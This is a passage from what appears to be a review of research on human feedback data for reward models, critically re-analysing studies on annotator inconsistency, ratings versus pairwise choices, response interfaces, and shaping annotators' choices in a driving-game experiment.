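A hate speech tutorial whose examples all contain slurs might similarly teach annotators to look for slurs. If every annotator read the same tutorial, existing records can't show whether it had this effect. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a large pool of examples. This would also create the variation that a later re-analysis needs.

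### Inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings used to train chatbots don't express any real preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a chatbot with a reward model.) They re-analysed PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which Americans rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. In their best-known result, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts.

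To measure inconsistency, the researchers had language models sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five ratings, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the annotator rated everything in the theme about the same. A ratio of 1 means the annotator's ratings within the theme varied as much as a random selection of their ratings.

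This ratio does not measure whether people change their minds, because the prompts in a theme differ. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from mildly nosy to dangerous. One annotator rates them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, while another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If five randomly chosen ratings from each person have a variance of 1,000, the first annotator's ratio is about 0.02 and the second's is 1. The second annotator might give the same ratings a month later, and might just be paying more attention to the differences between prompts.

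The same problem affects the finding that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels. But the measure may partly produce the correlation, because anyone who rates nearly everything in a dangerous theme close to 100 will have both a high average and a low ratio.

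The 18.6% figure also appears to combine two separate comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half of annotators changed the label on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 out of 150, which matches the reported figure, but removing the inconsistent half changed only 17 labels, or about 11%. The researchers also report no comparison with removing a random half, which would change the labels of some borderline prompts as well.

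PRISM offers a more direct test, because some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of such ratings that were at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no opinion to report, and only four as failures of measurement.

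The ratings alone can't justify that division, because an annotator who rates inconsistently may lack an opinion or may have one that the slider can't record reliably. Someone who finds a greeting fine still has to decide whether "fine" means 50 or 100, and a slider gives little help. The researchers based the classification on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings were classified as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that different causes can produce identical ratings.

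The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. These pairs probably include different responses to similar prompts, which an annotator can correctly score differently, such as 90 for a good answer and 30 for a bad answer to the same question. The overall rate stays between 54% and 55% regardless of how similar the prompts must be, even when they must be identical.

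For PluriHarms, the researchers compared prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, the average rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other, which looks like a wording effect. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). The individual changes went in both directions, as they would if annotators were unsure. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so there is no baseline for how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same.

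Ghafouri and colleagues added a small wording test in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one of them (p = 0.025). This is hard to reconcile with their report that only two people (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. The published spread implies a shift of about 26 points for one pair, and two people could hardly move the average that far even if everyone else moved by almost 15. The test is too small and too unclear to add much.

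To tell whether inconsistent ratings come from a faulty instrument or from the lack of a stable opinion, researchers would need to repeat items in more than one version of the instrument. If people become more consistent when the slider has clear labels, the original slider caused the inconsistency. If they stay inconsistent with every version, they probably have no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They did not test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators makes a better reward model.

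## Ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses

One annotator in the data behind *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Such an annotator may still know which of two greetings they prefer. This is one reason to ask for pairwise choices, which don't require annotators to decide what a 50 means. Ratings have other advantages, and a developer can convert them into choices later. If both formats captured the same preferences, the decision between them would depend mostly on cost. To test whether they do, researchers have collected ratings and choices for the same responses and counted how often they conflict.

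### From two ratings to a choice

Suppose an annotator gives the short answer about red wine on a carpet a 5 out of 7 and the longer answer a 6. Her ratings imply that she would choose the longer one. In general, two ratings $a_A$ and $a_B$ imply the choice

$$h(a_A, a_B) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } a_A > a_B \\ B & \text{if } a_A < a_B \\ \text{tie} & \text{if } a_A = a_B \end{cases}$$

Converting ratings into pairwise choices discards the size of the difference, so a 7 against a 1 counts the same as a 6 against a 5. But it produces a lot of data, because ratings of five responses to one prompt imply ten choices. One person's implied choices also never contradict each other, whereas someone who chooses directly can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

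Ratings and pairwise choices produce ties in different ways. On a seven-point scale, two responses tie whenever the annotator judges them to be less than a full point apart, and two good responses may both get the top score. In a pairwise choice, they tie only if the designer has included a tie button and the annotator clicks it.

How the developer handles ties affects the reward model. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer response B, 20% prefer response A and 40% call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, B wins two thirds of the remaining choices, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.69 higher than A. If each tie counts as half a win for both responses, B wins 60% and the gap is about 0.41. Dropping ties also removes from the training data any pair that every annotator calls a tie, although a reward model could usefully learn that the two responses are equally good.

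Some researchers drop slight preferences as well as ties. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged whether a chatbot answered their own questions better with or without access to personal information about them. They could rate one answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Of the 821 judgments that passed the quality checks, 148 were ties. The researchers built their reward model from only the 291 pairs with a strong preference, because a repeat test had shown that slight preferences were unreliable.

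Converting ratings causes another problem if different people rate the two responses. A lenient annotator might give A a 6 and B a 7, while a strict one would give them a 4 and a 5. Both prefer B, but if the lenient annotator rates only A and the strict one rates only B, then A wins by 6 to 5.

### Sixty percent disagreement

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of the two formats. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, write five short responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. For 500 pairs of responses, one group of 13 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the responses separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the pair equal. Four workers judged each item in each format, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three of them. The paper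 doesn't say how the researchers assigned workers to the formats. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also did both tasks, which gave another 42,000 comparisons.

The ratings and choices disagreed for about 60% of the pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5. (The text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables show these two figures the other way round.) The human results look like this:

| | Choice: tie | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
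|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed in 40.6% of pairs (the sum of the three cells on the diagonal). In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of pairs). The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%), so the conflict looks milder than it does from the 60% figure alone.

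Agreement between ratings and pairwise choices looks worse when pairs with a tie are left out. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those pairs, compared with the half expected by chance.

Agreement over the whole table is also not far above chance. If ratings and choices had nothing to do with each other but each format kept its overall shares of ties and winners, they would still agree this often:

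$$p_e = 0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 \approx 0.33$$

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.406 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.11$$

With 500 pairs, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. The two sets of labels are related, but only weakly.

Ratings produced more ties than choices did (40.8% compared with 30.9%), and the screens help explain why. The tie button on the choice screen read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", but nothing discouraged workers from giving two responses the same rating. Workers also gave a large share of the responses the top rating of 7. In the paper's examples, three workers' ratings are combined into one whole number before the comparison, so ratings of 5, 5 and 6 would tie with ratings of 4, 5 and 5, even though the first response received two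 more points in total.

However, the different numbers of ties can't directly explain much of the disagreement. With the totals in the table, the formats could still have agreed on about 90% of the pairs. More of the disagreement came from the formats producing ties on different pairs.

### Format or ordinary disagreement

Because different workers gave the ratings and the choices, the 60% figure reflects both the effect of the format and ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement separately by comparing one worker's choice with the combined choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called the pair equal. Agreement was 62.7%.

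The 40.6% agreement between formats includes no half credit. With half credit, which was used to score the choices, it becomes 40.6% + 45.0%/2 = 63.1%. Switching from ratings to choices therefore lowered agreement about as much as switching from three workers to a fourth.

The format may have a small effect that this comparison doesn't show. Panels of three are less erratic than single workers, so two panels using the same format would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time. A simple calculation that ignores ties puts their agreement between 63% and 68%. It would be near 63% if some pairs were obvious and workers chose at random on the rest, and near 68% if all pairs were equally hard. Since ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time, the difference in format could have lowered agreement by up to about five points. Part of that drop could also come from rounding or from lenient and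 strict raters scoring different responses.

A better check with these data would be whether agreement between the two formats is lower than agreement within each one. Each pair received four choices, so researchers could measure agreement within that format by comparing two workers' choices with those of the other two. They could do the same with the four ratings.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings and the separate ratings disagreed on which response was better. The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses side by side. That may be right, but the disagreement hardly changed even though both formats used the same scale. A simpler explanation is that any two rounds of labeling would disagree about this much, whatever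 the format.

Many of the conflicts seem to arise because the two responses are close in quality. Their ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats produced the same winner, and by 1.28 points when the formats produced different winners. The four pairwise choices were also more lopsided when the formats agreed. Random disagreement would produce this pattern, since small errors can reverse the order of two similar responses but rarely of two very different ones. Response length doesn't explain the conflicts, because preferred and rejected responses were equally long on average (49.5 words).

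The annotators' explanations, which the researchers collected for 50 instructions, are the best evidence of a real difference between the formats. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and no more than 30 words. The first response asked who was better at peeling oranges, while the second told a long story about sharing juice and then gave away the answer. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated each response on its own checked it against the instructions. They gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2 because it broke nearly every rule.

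It's plausible that annotators who see one response compare it with the instructions, while those who see two look for differences between them. But this example involves only a few annotators for each task, and other examples in the paper look more like chance. In one, raters gave one acceptable response 6, 7 and 5 and another 7, 6 and 7, but choosers preferred the first by two votes to one. The paper is also inconsistent about how ratings and choices differ. According to its abstract, people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they choose. In its discussion of the oranges example, the choosers favor density and the raters penalise it.

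### The same people in both formats

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had the same people use both formats, which removed one source of confusion in comparing them. The study used 720 conversations from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible responses. The annotators were 33 computer science graduate students. They had an hour of training, but their instructions about what "quality" meant were deliberately general. At different times, they rated single responses from 1 to 5 and compared the two responses, choosing one or saying that neither was better. Two students labeled each conversation in each format.

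| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, ratings and choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two people, both using ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both using choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |

The rest of the answers in each row are a tie on one side and a winner on the other. By every measure in the table, students agreed with themselves across formats at least as well as they agreed with each other within a format.

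The students were also far more consistent across formats than the workers in the earlier experiment. Their weighted kappa, which treats opposite winners as a worse disagreement than a tie against a winner, was 0.50. A similar calculation on Bansal and colleagues' human data gives only about 0.2. Using the same people for both formats can't explain the whole gap, because the responses, the training and the rating scale differed too. But the gap suggests that much of the 60% disagreement came from comparing one group of people with another.

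Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats "may be measuring different underlying phenomena", since the same people labeled the same responses differently in each. This doesn't follow, because the students never repeated a task in the same format, so we don't know how often their answers would have changed anyway.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten of its participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

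About 20% of the students' answers in each format were ties, which implies that both formats gave a tie for about 6% of pairs and the same winner for about 54%. So when a student's choice had a winner, her ratings produced the same winner about 68% of the time (54% out of 80%). People in the other study repeated their own choices at the same rate when the format stayed the same.

The match is partly luck. With 75 judgments from ten people, the 68.0% could easily be off by 10 points or more, and the two studies used different responses. The students may also have remembered some answers from the first format, which would make them look more consistent. Still, people's ordinary inconsistency is large enough that changing the format may have added little or nothing. A direct test would randomly assign people to rate twice, choose twice, or do one of each in either order, with the same time between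 the two rounds for everyone.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked at which items caused disagreement. They called an item ambiguous if two students' scores for it differed by three or more points. Few items were ambiguous in both formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same items were ambiguous in both. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item.

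With only two students per item, though, the overlap would be low even if some items were always divisive. Suppose two random people disagree about a divisive item 40% of the time in either format. Then only 40% of the divisive items that cause disagreement under ratings will also cause it under choices. An overlap of 0.25 is roughly twice what chance would produce, so disagreement seems to depend partly on the item.

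The most useful result for developers is that pairwise choices were not clearly more reliable than ratings. The students agreed about equally well in both formats, although people often prefer choices because comparing is supposed to be easier than scoring. Combining the two kinds of label barely changed agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for the choices, including how much better the preferred response was, and 0.45 when the researchers added the ratings.

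The chip company Nvidia trained a reward model with its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, which contains both ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev's later study did not train one.

### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues had too few human labels to train reward models, so they used labels from GPT-3.5. Their results therefore show how a language model's answers to two different prompts affect training, and are only indirect evidence about human annotators.

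GPT-3.5's ratings and choices agreed for 42.0% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.06. The same model did both tasks at temperature zero, so disagreement between annotators can't be the reason. But the prompts differed in more than the response format. The rating prompt included an instruction to think step by step before giving a number, while the choice prompt included an instruction to print only the choice. Either instruction could have changed the answers.

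The choice prompt also didn't mention ties. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 about each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie if its answer changed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as hedging more than people do, but its ties came from answers that depended on the order of the responses, whereas a person who clicks "equal" is judging the responses to be equally good.

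The two kinds of label required different training methods. For ratings, the researchers rescaled each score to a number $a'$ between 0 and 1 and trained the model to predict it by minimising

$$\big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to instruction $x$. For choices, they dropped the ties and used the Bradley-Terry loss. The ratings model could thus learn that two responses were both bad, while the choices model learned only which of two was better. Ratings were also cheaper to collect: 24,600 of them cost $150, and 46,500 choices cost $600.

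To measure what the reward models had learned, the researchers used best-of-n selection. Alpaca wrote $n = 64$ responses to a new instruction, the reward model scored them all, and the one with the highest score became the final answer:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_1, \dots, y_{64}} r(x, y_j)$$

This method doesn't change Alpaca itself, so differences between the final answers come from the reward models. It also makes the reward models' flaws easier to see. If a reward model slightly overvalues confident-sounding answers, the answer it scores highest among 64 is likely to sound confident.

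Workers then compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, on 553 new instructions. A tie counted as half a win. When the workers made pairwise choices, a randomly picked Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Responses selected by the ratings model won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the choices model won 45.1%. When workers instead rated each response separately, the choices model no longer did better than the ratings model. The ratings model beat random picking by 5.0 points and the choices model by 4.3.

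The paper draws 95% confidence intervals as error bars without printing the numbers. With 553 instructions and one judgment per comparison, they should extend about 4 points either way:

| Selection method | Win rate, judged by choice | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random Alpaca response | 33.9% | 30% to 38% |
| Best of 64, ratings model | 39.2% | 35% to 43% |
| Best of 64, choices model | 45.1% | 41% to 49% |

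The choices model's 5.9-point lead has an interval from about 0 to 12 points, so the evidence for a lead is borderline. The evidence that the evaluation format matters is weaker, because the lead fell from 5.9 points under choices to −0.7 under ratings, a change of 6.6 points with a margin of error of 7 or 8. These intervals also leave out random variation from training the reward models, although the researchers trained each one with three random seeds.

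Three further tests with GPT-3.5 as the judge support the pattern. In two, the researchers replaced the Alpaca-based reward models with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model related to BERT. In the third, they trained Alpaca on the responses that the original reward models had selected, then generated a single answer to each prompt.

| Test | Judged by choice: ratings model | Judged by choice: choices model | Judged by rating: ratings model | Judged by rating: choices model |
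|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, best of 64 | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| RoBERTa, ratings converted to choices before training | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| Alpaca trained on selected responses | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% |

In all three tests, the model did better when the judge used the format the model was trained on. Different training methods can't explain the whole pattern, because both reward models in the middle row used the Bradley-Terry loss. But those two models still learned from different pairs, because converting the ratings produced ties for 57.4% of pairs, which the researchers had to drop.

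The three rows use the same GPT-3.5 labels and the same 553 instructions, and the first two rows use the same choices model, so they are not independent replications. The advantage in the last row is only about one point in each direction.

GPT-3.5 also both labeled the training data and judged the results. If the rating prompt led it to favor careful compliance with instructions, a reward model trained on those ratings would select compliant responses, and GPT-3.5 would then rate them highly. So these tests are decent evidence that the two prompts led GPT-3.5 to apply different standards and that the reward models learned those standards. The evidence on whether human ratings and choices would lead to different reward models comes from the experiment with human judges, which was too small to settle the question and also used reward models trained on GPT-3.5's labels.

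In Kern and colleagues' experiment with tweets, by contrast, classifiers did no better when tested on labels from the layout they were trained on. Going from a rating to a choice is a bigger change than rearranging questions about the same tweet, and GPT-3.5's two prompts differed in other ways too. An advantage from matching formats is not a reason to prefer either one. Someone using a chatbot usually sees one answer at a time, which is closer to rating, but a company choosing between two versions of its chatbot wants to know which one people would pick.

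The win rates are out of date because Alpaca-7B, whose responses averaged about 50 words, and DaVinci-003 are both far weaker than any current chatbot. The human labels are less dated because they depend on how people judge responses. But people may find it harder to rate a long technical answer by itself than a short answer about oranges, which would change how the formats compare. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (August 2026), a survey of the field, still describes the relationships between the kind of feedback, the training method and the evaluation as often unclear.

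### Sliders, choices and rankings

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six response formats in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They wrote the paper in 2022 but published it in October 2026, with a note that its argument now matters for training chatbots from human feedback. Participants worked with an optimizer, a program that learns one person's preferences from their answers so far and proposes new options to match. Half of the participants used it to improve summaries of news articles, and the other half to improve the colors of photos.

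One group rated a single option at a time on a slider, and another chose between two options. The other four groups saw several options together. One rated them all on sliders, one ranked them without ties, one ranked them with ties allowed, and one placed them on a ranked scale with labels, which shows both the order of the options and the distances between them. All groups could answer "I don't know".

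Each person used only one format, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers assigned people at random. They kept only 360 of 635 participants, 30 for each combination of format and task, partly by removing those who answered too fast. If more people rushed with one format, this would have removed more people from that group, and those who remained would have been unusually careful.

People who rated one option at a time went through more rounds than people who chose between two, but they didn't necessarily see more options, because each of their rounds showed only one. For photos, they also took longer per round, even though they had half as much to look at. That fits the idea that scoring an option is harder than comparing it with another.

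The evidence on satisfaction is less clear. For summaries, people who chose between two options reported an average satisfaction of 63.75 out of 100, compared with 57.02 for those who used the single slider. The results section describes this difference as not significant, but the table gives p < 0.001. Each person answered for three articles, so the 90 answers per group may not be independent. A standard test that treats them as independent gives a test statistic of about 2.3. If each person's answers correlate at 0.5, the statistic falls to about 1.6, which chance could explain. For photos, satisfaction didn't differ significantly.

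People who had to rank summaries without ties answered "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could rank two summaries equally. For photos, the difference was smaller and not significant. Removing the tie option apparently doesn't always lead people to find a preference. Some use another button to avoid choosing, and without such a button they presumably pick more or less at random.

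Ou and colleagues recommend the ranked scale with labels and report that it led the optimizer to better results than the other formats. For summaries, however, their table shows no significant difference between the labeled scale and either of the other rankings in the optimizer's estimate of how much people liked the results. That estimate seems to have been higher for simple choices between two options.

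These estimates are hard to compare because the researchers used one kind of optimizer for the sliders and another for choices and rankings. In simulations, all the optimizers beat random search, but an optimizer could work better with one format than another. The optimizer for choices and rankings also discarded every tie and every "I don't know". The experiment therefore shows that people use these answers, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from them.

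## Experiments that change the preference question and learn a reward function

Researchers who compare ratings with choices can count the conflicts, but they can't tell which format is closer to what people want, because nobody knows the true value of each answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching participants the payoffs of a small driving game, so the true values were known. They then asked participants to choose between pairs of paths and learned a reward function from the choices. (A reward function gives a value to each move in a sequence, much as a reward model gives a score to a whole response.) They could then check the learned values against the ones they had taught. They published a revised version with two more experiments in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in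 2026.

### Two ways to judge a path

In the game, a delivery van moves across a grid one square at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Participants saw two short paths, usually of three moves each, and picked one.

An algorithm that learns from these choices has to assume something about how people make them. The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ on a path $p$:

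$$\text{return}(p) = \sum_{t \in p} r_t$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible decisions. If moves have no random outcomes,

$$\text{regret}(p) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{return}(p) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the most the van can still earn from a given square. Either quantity can go into the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of choosing path A over path B is $\sigma(\text{return}(A) - \text{return}(B))$ under the first assumption and $\sigma(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$ under the second.

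The paper illustrates the difference with a choice between collecting a coin and heading for a destination. Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. Path A goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on the last one, while path B goes three moves towards the destination. From the start, the van could earn at most 50 − 5 = 45 points.

| | Path A (coin) | Path B (towards the goal) |
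|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Most the van can still earn afterwards | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

If people compare partial return, 73% of them should choose the coin, but fewer than 1% should if they compare regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong comparison will therefore misinterpret the choices, even if everyone understands the game perfectly.

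### Three ways to influence the choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's assumption, rather than changing the algorithm as researchers usually do when an assumption is wrong. In each of their three main experiments, they randomly assigned people to a control condition, a condition meant to push choices towards partial return, or one meant to push them towards regret.

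To test how easily people's choices could shift, the first experiment displayed the quantities on the screen. One group saw each path's "score", and another saw its "opportunity cost" (its regret) along with the two totals needed to calculate it. The researchers didn't tell people to use these numbers. No real project could copy this design, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward function that the project is trying to learn.

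The second experiment trained people to use one of the quantities. They calculated it for several paths, got feedback on practice choices between paths, and learned which considerations to ignore. The third experiment changed only the question. For each target, the researchers ranked three candidate questions individually and then chose one by vote.

The table shows how often people chose the path that the target quantity favored.

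| What changed | Target | People (target, control) | Question in the target condition | Match, control | Match, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 64, 50 | "Which shows better behavior?" | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 65, 50 | "Which shows better behavior?" | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | "which path has the highest score so far?" | 53.7% | 75.5% |
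| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | "which path has the highest biggest possible final score" | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9, 9 | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 9, 9 | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first experiment, the control group saw the same question as the other groups, but in the other two experiments it saw "Which path do you prefer?" The training experiment therefore changed the question as well as the training, and its new questions require a calculation more than a preference.

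In all three control groups, choices matched regret more often than partial return. People apparently look ahead without prompting, as Knox and colleagues had found in the same game. Pushing them towards partial return means asking them to stop looking ahead, which can change their choices a lot. Pushing them towards regret can change their choices much less, and neither of the two successful attempts raised the match with regret above 76%.

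The paper reports significant shifts for every row except the last, where the difference was in the wrong direction (p = 0.71). However, the tests treat each choice as independent, even though nine or ten people per condition made about 50 choices each in the training and question experiments. Under that assumption, the test statistics calculated from the table's percentages are about 7.1 for training towards partial return, 2.3 for training towards regret, and 3.1 for the question about immediate outcomes. If one person's choices correlate at 0.1, the design effect is nearly 6, and the statistics fall to about 2.9, 0.9 and 1.3. Accounting for the use of the same pairs of paths in all conditions would raise the statistics somewhat. Still, only the shift from training towards partial return is clearly larger than chance would produce. The effect of the question alone is plausible but needs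 a larger experiment.

Some of the published p-values also don't fit the percentages. For training towards partial return, the paper reports p = 0.0012 in a test of the match rates, but a 22-point gap in almost 1,000 choices would give a p-value far below one in a million. For training towards regret, it reports p = 0.0025, but the percentages imply about 0.02.

The first experiment had enough people, but its groups judged different mixes of paths. One path ended the game early in 46% of the pairs shown to the partial return group and 41% of those shown to the regret group, compared with 21% for the control group. If choices on such pairs match the target more often, the mix alone would raise the partial return and regret groups' match rates above the control group's. But even if the control group had matched the target on every such pair, the mix would explain at most about 17 of the 27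 points for partial return and 11 of the 20 for regret.

The researchers also excluded many participants, either for failing a quiz about the game or for preferring a path that hit a sheep. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret result therefore compares the more careful half of the control group with nearly all of the regret group, which may have hidden part of the effect. In the question experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people. For the first experiment, they lost the record of how many people they removed.

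### From choices to reward functions

A shift in choices is useful to a developer only if it improves the learned reward function. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split each condition's choices into training sets of equal size and learned a reward function from each set. The algorithm already had the list of features, such as coins and bricks, so it only had to learn how much each one was worth. The researchers then calculated the best driving under the learned values and scored it with the true ones, on a scale where 0 is random driving, 1 is perfect and anything above 0.9 counted as near-optimal.

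They plot the share of near-optimal results as curves, without percentages. When the quantities were on the screen, the learned reward functions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did for both targets, except that the two groups tied for partial return at the largest training size. Part of the advantage for partial return may come from the mix of paths, because early endings made up more than twice as large a share of the paths that group judged as of the control group's, and the partial return algorithm relies on early endings.

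This reliance probably also explains why the algorithm often failed to learn a reward function that led to good driving after people were trained towards partial return, even though the training made their choices fit the algorithm's assumption much better.

Suppose the algorithm adds 2 points to every move, so that an ordinary move earns 1 point instead of costing 1. Paths A and B both have three moves, so both partial returns rise by 6 and the gap between them stays at 1, which means the choices fit both sets of values equally well. But with the second set, the van earns the most by driving around forever and never making its delivery. A pair in which one path ends early can rule out the second set, because the extra points add 2 to a path of one move and 6 to a path of three. An algorithm that assumes regret avoids this problem, since the extra points change which moves are best and therefore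 which path people should choose.

In the first experiment, the researchers deliberately collected many pairs with early endings. In the training experiment, they generated moves at random, as a real project might, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included an early ending. To test the explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, labeled according to the true rewards. The partial return algorithm then produced near-optimal driving more often at every training size. The same pairs made little difference to the algorithm that assumes regret, which supports the explanation and suggests that the improvement did not come merely from having 50 more correct labels.

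Training people to choose by regret worked better. It improved the reward functions learned by the regret algorithm and, with larger training sets, even those learned by the partial return algorithm, which did better with choices that violated its assumption than with choices that fit it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests a reason. When people choose by regret and the algorithm treats their choices as based on partial return, it learns how much worse each move is than the best available one. A van that always picks the move with the smallest loss drives perfectly. The quality of the reward function therefore depends on whether the choices contain the information needed to plan ahead, which a better fit between people and the algorithm's assumption doesn't guarantee.

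Changing only the question also led to near-optimal driving more often, for both targets. This is odd for regret, because the question about decision-making hadn't made choices match regret any better. The question may have changed which mistakes people made, for example by moving them from obvious pairs to close ones. The improvement may also be due to chance. The researchers divided the data in ten ways, but every division used the same choices by the same nine people, so an unusually good group would improve the whole curve.

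### Training in one game and choosing in another

Developers would usually have to train annotators on one task and have them label another, because they don't know the true rewards of the task they care about. In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then taught them a new game set in space, with gold nuggets, asteroid fields and different payoffs. Each condition had ten people.

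Training towards partial return carried over, raising the match from 60.0% to 86.3%, but training towards regret did not, with a match of 72.9% in the control group and 72.6% after training. The reward functions learned from the regret group's choices still improved, as they had with the question about decision-making, and the same doubts apply to this improvement.

The researchers blame fatigue. People in the regret group found it harder to focus than those in the partial return group and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had learned. But they rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). A simpler explanation is that regret is hard to calculate on an unfamiliar map. To find a path's partial return, a person adds up three numbers, whereas regret requires working out the best route from wherever the path ends. The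 control group was also choosing by something close to regret already.

The second follow-up changed the question in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, one of which had a sheep on it. With random outcomes, a good decision can end badly. Regret then has to leave out luck, so it becomes

$$\text{regret}(p) = \sum_{t \in p} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

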